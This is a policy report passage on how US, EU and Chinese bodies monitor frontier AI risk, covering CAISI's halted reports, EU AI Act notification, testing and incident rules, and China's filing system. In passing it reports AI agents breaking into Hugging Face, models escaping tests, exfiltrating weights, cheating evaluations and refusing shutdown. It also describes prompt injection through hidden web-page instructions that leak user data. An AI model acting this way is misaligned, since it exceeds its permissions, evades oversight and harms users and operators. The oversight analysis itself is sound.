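The agencies' deadline was 1 August, according to *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* (Latham & Watkins, 2026). They finalised the framework that month, but CBS News reported on 10 September that the government had not published it. In early August, *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) reported that the White House and the companies were working on secret safety measures while members of Congress criticised an "ad-hoc" strategy.

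The public therefore knows little beyond the outline in the order. On 9 October the Federation of American Scientists pointed out that people outside the process still had no definition of a covered frontier model and no criteria for becoming a trusted partner. The order explains some of this secrecy because it makes the benchmarks classified. But it does not require the agencies to keep the framework secret, and a company deciding whether to join, or a hospital hoping for early access, would need to know its terms. The order also does not require the government or the companies to say who takes part.

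### The halt to public reports

About a week after Trump signed the order, the Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments of models while the government put the order into effect. The report, which Hindustan Times carried as *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, names Sean Cairncross, then the national cyber director, among those officials. Cairncross and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted model evaluations to give more weight to security, and some colleagues thought that Cairncross also wanted control of the process. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advised Trump on AI, warned that overzealous testing by any agency could slow down the companies.

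CAISI kept testing models and working with other agencies, but it no longer spoke publicly. It had already taken down the announcement of its agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI after the White House told it to in May. The text is still available on a press-release service. A national-security memorandum that the White House published in the same week as the order mentioned security officials in its section on AI threats, but not CAISI.

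OpenAI defended CAISI and called for it to have more money and responsibility. Its praise for CAISI's technical skill may well be deserved, but the company also had a commercial reason to prefer a civilian tester it had worked with since 2024. Analysts told the Journal that under the order, national-security officials might judge a model risky and slow its release.

The centre was still not publishing its research in November, although a pause during the order's implementation should have ended in August, when the agencies finished the framework. Members of Congress were asking in August why the reports had stopped. There was one exception, from a private company. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reported on 28 October that Scale AI had released a benchmark called DualChem to help agencies judge the risks of models in chemistry. A published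 test helps other researchers, but it does not replace the government's findings about particular models.

### Three directors in four months

The centre lacked stable leadership during these months. In April 2026 the administration hired Collin Burns, a former Anthropic and OpenAI researcher, to run it. Burns gave up his Anthropic shares and moved across the country for the job, but the White House removed him after four days. The administration was in a dispute with Anthropic at the time, and officials were reportedly worried about his ties to the company.

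Chris Fall replaced him and served for three months. When Fall resigned in July, NIST's director, Arvind Raman, took over as acting head, according to *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026). This accidentally helped with the June order, which requires the agencies to consult the commerce secretary through the director of NIST, because the official they must go through was now also running the testing centre. But Raman also has to run the rest of NIST.

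The centre also lost its head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, who had helped invent a standard method of training chatbots from human feedback. He held the post from 2024 to 2026 and is now an adviser, according to the introduction to his lectures, *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (2026). He also sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board and its safety and security committee, so he advises the government's testers while helping to oversee one of the companies they test.

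### GPT-5.6 and the weight of technical findings

In the summer of 2026 the administration delayed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and then approved it. Transformer, a publication that covers AI policy, reports that CAISI was only peripherally involved. Transformer covered the approval while Fall was CAISI's director, so officials made both decisions before finishing the framework meant to govern such cases.

Transformer noticed that OpenAI's model card for GPT-5.6, the document in which a developer describes a model and its tests, listed several vulnerabilities found by AISI and none found by CAISI. This suggests that AISI's work reached the people who could fix the model. It is only weak evidence that CAISI found nothing, because its testers may have shared their findings privately or found problems they could not describe publicly.

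Technical findings may still have carried weight in the decision, even though CAISI played only a small part in it. The NSA or another agency may have run its own tests and used the results to persuade senior officials. Outsiders cannot tell, because CAISI was no longer publishing assessments and the NSA's benchmarks are classified. If officials delayed GPT-5.6 because of a particular test result and approved it because OpenAI had fixed the problem, that would suggest monitoring worked as intended. But a delay that began with general alarm and ended after lobbying would look much the same from outside.

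The limited public information about a similar case, Mythos, supports the more political explanation. CAISI seems to have tested Mythos only days before the model went offline, and Transformer attributes what followed mostly to a struggle among presidential advisers and business leaders. If the same happened with GPT-5.6, the government had the information in time but made little use of it, and faster testing would not help. Calculating a decision lag for GPT-5.6 would require knowing when officials received the results.

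### Why the budget comparisons differ

The Associated Press's *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, published on 8 November 2026, put the centre's annual budget at about one-eighth of its British counterpart's. Transformer had put the centre's funding at a little over one-sixth of the UK institute's.

Most of the difference comes from a $10 million loan from the Technology Modernization Fund, a federal fund for upgrading government technology. The Associated Press counts only the $10 million a year that Congress provides, while Transformer adds the loan, spread over two years, to get $15 million for 2026. Multiplying each US figure by its reported ratio gives a British budget of about $80 million for the Associated Press and just under $90 million for Transformer, so the two sources roughly agree on AISI's budget. If that budget were $85 million, the ratio would be 8.5 without the loan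 and 5.7 with it.

The Associated Press figure is better for judging what the centre can count on each year, since a loan runs out, while Transformer's is better for judging what it could spend in 2026. Neither includes what the NSA spends on testing AI models, so the figures are useful for comparing the two institutes but of little use for comparing the two governments' total effort. Some of AISI's budget may also go to grants for outside researchers. Transformer reports that AISI has more than three times as many staff as the centre, a smaller gap than in funding.

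Even $15 million, the higher figure, is very little for a body that tests the products of some of the world's richest companies. More money would let the centre run more tests, but it would not require anyone to act on the results.

### Secret tests and public findings

There are good reasons to keep some tests secret. If the NSA published its cyber benchmarks, developers could train models to pass them, and foreign governments could learn which methods of attack American officials consider most dangerous. AISI keeps many of its test questions private to stop developers from training models to pass them. Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic congressman who wants compulsory government reviews, argues that outside testing organisations lack the capacity and security clearances to replace those reviews, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. Clearances matter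 if a tester needs to compare a model's abilities with what intelligence agencies know about real attacks.

Classifying a test also makes its flaws harder to find. Good tests of AI agents are hard to design, and Sayash Kapoor, a researcher who studies them, gave the Associated Press the example of an agent that books a flight. A test that checks only whether the flight was booked can miss a serious error the agent made along the way. When a test is classified, outside scientists can't check it for such flaws, leaving only people inside the process, who may have designed the test themselves, to find them.

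The Federation of American Scientists, which works on science policy, accepts that the benchmarks will stay classified but objects to the concentration of power. It proposes that the Defense Department appoint federally funded research centres, such as MITRE or MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, to assess the evaluation standards. These centres already have secure facilities and cleared staff, and they don't depend on money from AI developers. Government agencies would still make the final decision. The Federation admits that adding another assessor would take time and resources but considers this manageable. It also wants NIST to publish criteria for trusted partners, because early access to a powerful model is valuable and no company can currently show that it qualifies.

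This is a sensible proposal because it separates whether a test should be secret from whether anyone should check the tester, which the June order treats as one question. The proposal's weakness is that the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, would choose the assessors. They would be independent of OpenAI or Anthropic, but much less independent of the officials whose work they were checking.

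The US government could classify its hardest tests and still publish a summary of each model's results, perhaps after giving the developer time to fix any weaknesses. The DeepSeek evaluation reported which models had failed and how often, without giving attackers much they could use, and AISI did something similar with its Zero Energy results. The argument for keeping the NSA's methods secret therefore does little to justify the halt at CAISI, which had been publishing assessments for more than a year without any obvious harm to security.

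### The White House takes over

On 4 October 2026 Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. According to Cybernews' *Trump announces "Super Intelligence Force" to ensure America dominates in AI*, its other leaders include the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission and the Pentagon's chief technology officer. Trump named no one from NIST. The Force has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities and on what the federal government should do. It is also reviewing how the government learns of breaches and other incidents, and will recommend improvements that need no new law.

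*Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) describes how, by mid-October, the Force had started work and was telling AI companies to report incidents. The 120 days run into February 2027, so its findings were not due by December. Trump has also asked his council of science and technology advisers for a report on AI risks.

It is unclear whom CAISI reports to. Two anonymous former officials told the Associated Press that the centre's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, which the article did not name. The White House did not answer specific questions about the centre. Critics fear that political staff could alter or suppress findings that embarrass the industry. Others think that closeness to the president could bring the centre more attention and money. AISI gained from a similar move into the Cabinet Office, but the British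 government announced that move and AISI has continued to publish. An informal arrangement leaves no public record of who asked for a finding, who saw it or whether anyone changed it.

The officials above CAISSI have kept changing too. Cairncross, who had put the June order into effect, lost his post in November to Kirsten Davies, the Defense Department's chief information officer, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Replaces Cybersecurity Official After Tech Outages*. Trump had said the Super Intelligence Force would report to him and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, but Stephen Miller had replaced her by the time Cairncross left.

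In June the House Science Committee advanced a bill by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, that would write the centre into law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The bill would raise the centre's funding to $20 million, the most that House spending rules then allowed, and order a study of whether to move it out of NIST. The Russian newspaper Vedomosti reported on 24 November that House Republicans still hoped to pass a bill from the summer that Obernolte co-wrote before the new Congress met on 3 January. That bill would give the centre $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029, more than either estimate of AISI's budget.

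Gottheimer and the New York Republican Mike Lawler introduced a different kind of bill on 10 November. Their American AI Security Act would require developers to give the NSA access to covered models, along with information about training, safety tests and release plans. The NSA would have 30 days, with a possible 30-day extension, for a review covering chemical, biological and radiological weapons as well as hacking. A developer would generally have to carry out the NSA's recommendations before release, but could go ahead if the government missed its deadline. Access would no longer depend on companies' goodwill, though the NSA would judge the models in secret.

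Democrats won both chambers in November's elections. They will have at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, well short of the two-thirds in each chamber needed to override Trump's veto. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, was rewriting another bill to expand the reporting of safety incidents.

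## How the EU AI Office learns about general-purpose models with systemic risk

The European Union's AI Office can legally require a company to answer questions about a model and to open that model for testing. Neither AISI nor its American counterpart can do this. The Office belongs to the European Commission, the EU's executive, and supervises companies that supply general-purpose AI models in the EU, wherever they are based. Its powers come from the AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024. The companies' duties began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them, including through fines, until 2 August 2026.

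The EU AI Act defines a general-purpose AI model as one that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. Developers have extra duties if their model has systemic risk, which is large-scale risk specific to the most capable models. The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants* lists the dangers these developers must address: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents, loss of control, hacking, harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights. The American order of June 2026 is much narrower because its threshold concerns only hacking.

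### The compute threshold (Article 51)

Article 51 of the AI Act, in the European Commission's consolidated text of July 2026, classifies a general-purpose model as having systemic risk if it has "high impact capabilities", meaning that it matches or exceeds the most advanced models, or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The law presumes high-impact capabilities if the model's training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) put the cost of such a training run at tens of millions of euros and noted that only a handful of companies were developing models with systemic risk.

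Leading models now take far more than 10^25 operations to train, so a company could hardly train a frontier model from scratch without crossing the threshold. Smaller models are more likely to stay below it, because a developer can train a small model on the output of a large one. In its published answers to questions about the Act, the European Commission says that the developer of such a model counts the operations that produced the training data, unless that data is public, but not those that trained the large model. The small model may therefore gain much of the large one's ability and still stay under 10^25.

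The Commission can itself classify a model below the computing-power threshold as having systemic risk, but it would have to find out about the model first, and it does not expect developers below the threshold to notify it. Although the legal definition is based on capability, in practice the amount of computing power determines whether a company has to notify the Commission.

The Commission accepts that training compute is an "imperfect proxy", as Slaughter and May's *Long-awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* notes. The Act requires the Commission to change the threshold when technical progress makes this necessary, which it can do without a new law. The threshold was still 10^25 in July 2026. Raising it would exclude older models that are no longer near the frontier, while lowering it would include more small, efficient models, along with many harmless ones.

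### Notification and the public list (Article 52)

Under Article 52, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of a model reaching high-impact capabilities, or of it becoming known that the model will reach them. The Commission expects developers to estimate the computing power for a large pre-training run (the long first phase of training on broad data) before they start it, because they have to reserve the chips in advance. The Office should therefore hear about most models well before their release.

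If the Commission learns of a model that nobody has reported to it, it can designate the model as having systemic risk. It can also designate a model below the threshold, based on criteria such as the model's autonomy and the tools it can use. After six months, the developer of a designated model can ask the Commission to reconsider, but must give new reasons.

The Commission must also publish and update a list of the models with systemic risk, while protecting trade secrets. The list would show outsiders which models the Office is supposed to monitor. The Commission's web page on Article 52 describes this duty but links only to guidelines, not to a list. Press reports from the first months of enforcement give no number of notified or listed models. It is therefore unclear how many notifications the Office has received, and outsiders cannot easily check whether a particular company has complied.

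### A training run that grows

Suppose a company plans a ten-week training run that uses 8 × 10^23 operations a week, or 8 × 10^24 in total. This is below the threshold, so the company does not notify the Commission. At the end of week 8, the company decides to extend the run to 15 weeks, which will bring the total to 1.2 × 10^25. The model will not pass the threshold until halfway through week 13, but the company knows at the end of week 8 that it will, so it must notify the Commission by the end of week 10.

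The notification must contain enough information to show that the model meets the condition. According to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*, this includes the estimated amount of computing power and how it was calculated. The company chooses the method and can base the calculation on the model's design or on the hardware it is using.

The company can also argue that its model is an exception and presents no systemic risk. It could show that the model is less capable than the most advanced ones, but this is hard in week 10, when the model is unfinished. The Commission may consider evidence that the company sends later. Safeguards generally do not help the company's case, because the Commission assesses the risk the model would present without them. The extra duties begin when the model passes the threshold in week 13, even if the Commission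 has not yet replied, and end if the Commission accepts the company's arguments.

In week 10 the Office knows that a large model is coming and who is making it. This partly solves the circular problem Kwon and Casper described, in which a regulator cannot ask about a system it has never heard of. But neither the Office nor the company knows how capable the model will be. Article 52 does not require the company to send test results, a description of its safeguards or a release date. The Office also cannot verify the compute estimate without asking for more information.

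The company does not have to notify the Commission again if it later improves the finished model a great deal through further training, because the Commission treats everything a company develops from one large pre-training run as a single model. The Commission chose this rule for legal certainty, since companies change their models constantly and nobody has found a good way to decide when a changed model becomes a new one. The drawback is that the Office receives no new notification when a model's abilities jump between versions.

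The rule also extends a grace period to some later releases. Models that were on the EU market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. A company could release a product under a new name in late 2026 and still qualify for the grace period if it built the product from the same pre-training run as one of those older models. The Commission concedes that outsiders may need unpublished technical details to tell whether a release is a new model.

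### Documents and incident reports (Articles 53 and 55)

Article 53 requires developers to keep technical documentation about a model, including how they developed it and how much energy it consumed. They give the documentation to the Office only when it asks. National authorities can ask the Office to obtain documents for them. Developers of open-source models are normally exempt, but not if the model has systemic risk. Developers must also publish a summary of the content they used for training, the only one of these documents that the public is certain to see.

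The documentation is more useful for investigating a known concern than for discovering a new one, since somebody at the Office must first decide which model to look at. An incident report can give the Office a reason to look at a particular model. Article 55, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces in *Article 55*, requires developers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents and possible corrective measures to the Office "without undue delay", but does not set a number of days. The Commission published a template for these reports in November 2025, according to MLex's *EU provides template for reporting serious incidents involving AI models*.

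The European Commission counts an incident as serious if it leads, directly or indirectly, to a death, to serious harm to health, property or the environment, to serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or to a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights. It also counts serious cybersecurity breaches involving the model or its hardware, such as the theft of the model's parameters or the model copying them out of the company's systems. Most of these criteria depend on harm that has already happened, so a developer might not have to report a model's failed attempt to escape from a test environment, although such an attempt can be a valuable early warning. The British government mentioned near misses in its October 2026 plans for incident reporting.

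Commission officials said in Financial Express' *Europe’s stricter AI rules to kick in from August 2* that OpenAI and Anthropic told the Commission about their models' break-ins of July 2026 before making them public. The officials described private contacts and said they would see whether to follow up "more formally". It is unclear whether either company also filed a report under Article 55. The early warning is a good sign for the Office, but the companies had decided to disclose these cases anyway.

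### What signatories of the Code of Practice submit

The Act requires developers to assess and reduce systemic risks but leaves much of the detail open. Independent experts supplied some of that detail in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published on 10 July 2025. Signing the Code is voluntary, and companies can follow it to show that they comply with the Act. The Code's safety and security chapter, which applies only to developers of models with systemic risk, gives the Office regular information that the Act alone does not guarantee.

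Under the Safety and Security chapter of the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a signatory sends the AI Office a framework explaining how it will assess and limit systemic risks across its models. For each model, it also submits a report that describes the model, its test results and its safeguards, and explains why the company considers the remaining risk acceptable. This report is normally due by the time the company places the model on the EU market, so the Office may have no time to study it before release.

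The chapter also sets deadlines for the reports that Article 55 requires "without undue delay". A signatory must make a first report within two days for serious disruption to critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. These periods start when the company learns of its model's involvement, so a company that monitors its models poorly may report an incident long after it happens and still meet the deadline.

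Signatories can also have outsiders test their models. This should make the model reports more credible, but a test's value depends on who does it. The AI Office has been working with experts on the European Commission's future requirements for evaluators' qualifications and independence.

In October 2026, the news site Arab48 listed OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral among the Code's signatories. xAI signed the safety chapter in 2025 but not the chapters on transparency and copyright. Meta refused to sign the Code but must still obey the Act. If it has a model with systemic risk, it must explain to the Commission why its own way of complying is adequate. The Office may learn as much from that explanation, but it will find it harder to compare Meta's models with those of companies that follow the Code.

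### Alerts from the scientific panel (Article 90)

A scientific panel of 60 independent experts also helps the Office. The panel had held its first meeting by the end of July 2026. Under Article 90, it can send the Office a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk across the EU, or that a model belongs in the systemic-risk category. In the alert, the panel must name a contact at the company and describe the facts and its reasons.

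Alerts from the scientific panel could catch the small, efficient models that the compute threshold misses. A researcher on the panel may notice that a model performs far better than its size suggests, whether or not its developer has notified anyone. Under the Act, the Commission "may" then use its powers to look into the matter, but it does not have to.

The expert panel can ask the Commission to demand information from a developer. According to *Recital 163*, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, this mechanism exists to equip the panel for its tasks. But the panel has to justify each request, and the Commission decides whether to send it to the developer. If a developer has described a model only vaguely, the panel may struggle to gather enough evidence to justify asking for more information.

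It is unclear whether the panel has issued an alert. Reports of the Commission's first requests for information do not mention one, and most of the panel's period of operation falls after July 2026.

### Requests for information and access (Articles 91 and 92)

Article 91 lets the Commission demand a developer's documentation and any other information it needs to check compliance with the Act. Each request must state its purpose, what the Commission wants, the deadline, and the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. The Office can hold a "structured dialogue" with the company first. Limiting requests to compliance still allows most questions about dangerous capabilities, because developers of models with systemic risk must assess and reduce large-scale risks.

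If the answers are insufficient, the Office can test the model itself under Article 92, after consulting a board of representatives from the member states. It can also test a model to investigate systemic risks, particularly after an alert from the scientific panel. The Commission can appoint independent experts to carry out the tests.

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) allows the European Commission to demand access to a model, including its source code, its weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) and the computers that run it. Evaluators can ask for everything the company's own employees can use, and the company may not impose technical limits that seriously hamper the tests. This is much more access than AISI usually gets.

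The Commission can also make the company stop logging the work of the Commission's evaluators. This helps keep the test questions secret, a precaution that AISI takes too. Without its own record, though, the company might find it harder to dispute a result.

When the Commission chooses outside experts, it must consider whether they share owners, managers or staff with a developer, and whether they have had contracts with one within at least the previous 12 months. Many people who know how to test frontier models work with the companies that make them, so applying this rule strictly could leave few candidates. The Commission can instead appoint members of the scientific panel directly.

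The Commission can keep a model off the market before it opens proceedings for a fine if it finds preliminary evidence of an infringement and an urgent risk of serious damage. But its powers are new, and reports up to mid-October 2026 describe no evaluation under Article 92. In May 2026, before it could compel companies, the Commission depended on them to offer access and was still talking to Anthropic about Mythos, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*.

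Access to a model's weights would also create a security problem, because anyone who stole them from the Commission could run the model without safeguards. When journalists asked in May how the Commission would protect its access, a spokesperson promised to take the necessary precautions but gave no details.

### The Office's own monitoring

The Office is supposed to follow the market even when no company has sent it anything. On 31 July 2026 the Commission announced that 38 more people would join the Office to monitor AI companies, according to WSOC-TV's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking*. The article does not give the Office's total staff or the number who could test a frontier model. The Office also enforces other rules, including some on labelling chatbots and deepfakes, so not all of its staff can work on systemic risk.

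Alessandro Abate, a computer scientist at Oxford, became the Office's lead scientific adviser. The Office has also invited bids for technical assistance on AI safety, and one part of the contract covers testing AI agents. The Joint Research Centre, the Commission's in-house science service, can supply research on how to classify and evaluate models, though it is unclear exactly how much of the Office's work the Centre does.

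etailment's *KI-Anbieter erhalten erste AI-Act-Anfragen* (2026), citing the German technology site Heise, reports that in September 2026 the Commission was also preparing secure environments in which to test the most advanced models itself. Without them, the Commission would struggle to use its Article 92 powers to test models safely. It did not say which models it would test or when. AISI has a lead of almost three years, so the Office is unlikely to catch up quickly without paying for outside expertise.

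Others can also bring information to the Office. By August 2026 the Commission had opened one tool for whistleblowers to report violations and another for complaints. Companies that build products on someone else's general-purpose model have a separate Commission channel, where they can complain if the developer has withheld documentation or broken its duties on incidents and security. These companies use the model every day and may notice faults that the developer has not reported, but they also have a reason to stay quiet because their products depend on the developer.

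### The first binding requests

The Office sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August 2026, within a month of the Commission gaining its new powers, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. One set covered model safety and security, independent external testing, and how developers monitor their models after release. The other went to companies that had not published a detailed summary of their training data and had not taken part in informal talks with the Office about compliance.

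Sources disagree about how many companies had to answer questions about safety. Mondaq reports that more than 30 companies received the requests about training data but gives no number for the safety requests. Boursorama's *Après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations à des dizaines d'entreprises* (2026) quotes the Commission as saying that requests on the two subjects combined went to more than 30 companies. Arab48 says the Commission was reviewing more than 30 companies' replies about safety and security. Boursorama's account is closest to the Commission's own words, and it leaves open the possibility that only a few companies received the safety questions. This would be plausible, because few companies develop models with systemic risk.

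The Commission did not name the recipients at first. In October Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for digital policy, confirmed that they included OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese companies, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic* (2026). The requests to Chinese companies are notable because AISI and CAISSI have had to study Chinese models from the outside. The Commission can threaten a company's access to the European market, but this threat is weaker against a developer that gives its models away and earns little in Europe.

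The requests came between six and seven weeks after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The Commission had no power to compel an answer for almost three of those weeks, so the Office acted fairly quickly for a regulator. A request is only the first step in an inquiry, and in mid-October the Commission was still reviewing the replies and had not accused any of the recipients of breaking the law. The public may never learn what the replies say, because Article 91 does not require the Commission to publish them.

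### Self-reported information and unreleased models

Developers produce most of the information that reaches the Office. They estimate their own computing power, test their own models, decide whether an incident is serious and write the documentation. The Commission can fine a company up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, and it has five years to impose the fine. The threat of losing 3% of turnover gives a large developer a strong reason not to lie when answering a formal request, but less reason to look hard for problems that it would then have to report.

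A company would find it difficult to hide a frontier model that it sells to millions of people, but it could more easily hide a bad test result or a safeguard that does not work. The Office might learn about these from a whistleblower, or from its own tests once it begins running them. It has much stronger legal powers than AISI, but until it runs its own tests it has less direct knowledge of how the models behave.

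The Act also applies only to models on the EU market. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act*, a guide by an association of privacy professionals, notes that the definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before release. Yet Article 52 requires developers to notify the Commission during training, before the model is on the market. The two rules are easy to reconcile if the company intends to release the model in the EU, but a company that says it is training a model purely for research could argue that it does not have to notify the Commission.

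The European Commission considers internal use of a model to count as placing it on the market at least when the model is essential for providing a product or service to others in the EU, or when it affects the rights of people there. A model that sorts a company's European job applicants would meet this test. A model that helps engineers write the code for the company's next model is a harder case, because customers never use the first model directly, but the product they buy might not exist without it.

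This uncertainty affects the models that a monitoring body has most reason to watch, including the unreleased ones that AISI warned Burnham about in November. Virkkunen maintains that the Act covers a model's whole life cycle, and the Commission questioned OpenAI and Anthropic after incidents involving models under test. But if a developer sold a model in the United States and withheld it from Europe, the Office would have a weak legal claim to information about it, even though an attack by the model could reach European computers as easily as American ones.

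## How the Chinese state and its affiliated institutes monitor frontier AI risk

China also requires AI companies to report to the government. They must file a chatbot with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, before offering it to the Chinese public. The filing mostly concerns what the chatbot will say. Most published Chinese work on dangerous capabilities comes from institutes outside the government, whose ties to the state vary a good deal.

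The CAC, the Ministry of State Security and CNCERT are all state bodies. The ministry is the main civilian intelligence service. CNCERT is the national emergency response team for cybersecurity and has been under the CAC since a reorganisation in 2018.

Three other bodies are state-affiliated. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT) is a think tank under the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. The Shanghai AI Laboratory is a research institute founded in 2020 with government backing. The China AI Safety and Development Association is a network of universities and institutes whose leaders say they have the government's support. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) describes this claim as credible but the exact relationship as unclear.

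Concordia AI runs the most regular public tracking of frontier risks in China. It describes itself as an independent social enterprise and works with some of the state-affiliated institutes, but it has no official monitoring role.

### What the filing system asks for

China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services took effect on 15 August 2023. They require a security assessment and a filing from any company whose public service could shape opinion or mobilise people, which covers almost every general-purpose chatbot. The company applies through the provincial office of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) and submits its user agreement, its rules for labelling training data, its list of blocked keywords, a set of test questions and a report on its own security assessment. Officials can also test the model with their own questions. The CAC publishes the names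 of services that complete the process; 302 had done so by the end of 2024.

TC260, the technical committee that writes China's cybersecurity standards, set the pass marks in February 2024. A company must draw at least 1,000 questions at random from its bank of at least 2,000 test questions, and at least 90% of the model's answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a sample of questions it should refuse, and no more than 5% of a sample it should answer. The 5% limit stops companies from passing with a chatbot that refuses to discuss anything sensitive.

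The questions cover 31 risks, including subversion of state power, violence, discrimination, breaches of privacy and trade secrets, and inaccurate answers in fields such as medicine. The tests show how a model responds to questions, not what it is able to do. A model that cannot write working malware would pass, and so would one that can but refuses. The second is more dangerous because a jailbreak could bypass its refusal, as could further training if the model is open-weight.

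TC260 advised companies to be careful with AI that might deceive people, copy itself or help someone make biological or chemical weapons, but its advice included no test. The final versions of China's first national standards on AI security, published in 2025, still dealt with current harms rather than frontier risks, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #21*.

The rules also exempt companies that develop a model without offering it to the public in mainland China, so a laboratory can use a powerful model internally for months before it has to file anything. The EU also has difficulty monitoring unreleased models, but it requires developers to notify the AI Office once they know a model will pass a compute threshold, which China's filing requirement does not have.

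Still, a company cannot legally launch a public AI service in China without going through the CAC, and the British and American institutes have no equivalent power. The CAC could probably use the same process to require tests of hacking or biological capabilities, since TC260 can revise a standard without a new law.

### The policy basis for monitoring frontier risks

TC260, China's national cybersecurity standards committee, sets out the Chinese view of AI risks in its AI Safety Governance Framework. It published the first version in 2024 and version 2.0 on 15 September 2025. Digital Policy Alert's *National Cybersecurity Standardisation Technical Committee adopted the Artificial Intelligence Safety Governance Framework* lists CNCERT, the national computer emergency response team, as a joint issuer of version 2.0. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer,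 2025) explains that the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) guided the work but that the framework is not binding.

Sheehan and Singer found that version 2.0 of the AI Safety Governance Framework discussed catastrophic risks in more depth than its predecessor. They also found more concern about the abuse of open-source models and the loss of control over AI. TC260 also introduced principles for grading risks by severity, according to SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*. Wang Yingchun, a researcher at the Shanghai AI Laboratory, wrote on the CAC's website that the framework's core objective had changed from preventing risks to keeping the technology under human control. China Daily reports that he called this a "major leap" and listed humanity's long-term survival among what the framework was meant to protect.

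This is strong language for an official website, but the framework does not require developers to test models or report results. It guides the people who write standards, and any duties would have to come from those standards or from a law.

In October 2025 the legislature added an article on AI to the Cybersecurity Law, and the amendment took effect on 1 January 2026. Under the article, the state is to strengthen AI risk monitoring, risk assessment and safety supervision, and to support research, training data and computing infrastructure. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23* describes the article as a sign of continued political attention that introduces no new legal requirements. The article does not specify which agency should monitor AI risks or what companies must tell that agency.

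In April 2025 Xi Jinping told the Politburo, the Communist Party's senior leadership, that China should build systems for technical monitoring, early warning of risks and emergency response. At Davos in January 2025, Ding Xuexiang, one of the country's top seven officials, called unchecked global competition in AI a "gray rhino", a term for a likely danger that people neglect. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* adds that he compared safety to a car's brakes, which drivers need to accelerate with confidence. Premier Li Qiang said at the World AI Conference in July 2025 that humans should always control AI, according to Concordia AI's *Special Edition*.

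Concordia AI reports that a standards body later issued guidelines for responding to AI emergencies, though they mentioned frontier risks only briefly.

TC260 replaced version 2.0 of the framework with version 3.0 on 14 September 2026. According to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), research institutes and companies, including the CAC's own data and technology centre, again drafted it under the CAC's guidance. OhmyNews' *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고, 우리는 무엇을*, a Korean commentary, describes version 3.0 as much more practical. The new framework grades risks on a five-level scale and covers AI agents separately. The drafters recommend that each agent have its own identity and as few permissions as possible, and that a person approve its high-risk actions. They also discuss models that cheated in evaluations or refused to shut down.

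The same framework lists threats to the state's ideology among the risks of AI, along with "cognitive warfare" and supply chains cut by foreign export controls. A Chinese official monitoring AI risks therefore has a much wider brief than an evaluator at AISI, and has to divide attention between dangerous capabilities and political content. Dangerous capabilities seem to be getting more attention than before. In September 2026, Concordia AI reported that the regulator had flagged both loss of control and the combination of AI with biology as risks.

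### The OpenClaw warnings

The Chinese state issued its clearest public series of AI warnings in early 2026, about OpenClaw, an open-source agent that spread rapidly in China. People install it on their own computer or a rented server, where it can carry out tasks for them. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26* traces how the authorities responded.

1. On 5 February the industry ministry's vulnerability database warned of "relatively high security risks" in certain versions of OpenClaw.
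2. In mid-March CNCERT described the dangers in more detail. Someone could hide instructions in a web page that made the agent leak its user's data. The agent could also misunderstand a request, and some of its plug-ins were malicious.
3. About a week later the Ministry of State Security published a guide called the "Safe Lobster Farming Manual", after the agent's nickname. It warned that OpenClaw could spread misinformation.
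4. CNCERT then gave separate advice to ordinary users, companies, cloud providers and developers, while TC260 drafted a guide covering everything from installation to removal.

The warnings reached a large audience. A topic about the lobster manual passed a million views on the social network RedNote, and WeChat users forwarded a People's Daily report on CNCERT's notice more than 100,000 times. An industry alliance began testing the security of cloud platforms that host the OpenClaw agent. CAICT and two universities found a vulnerability in OpenClaw and published a fix.

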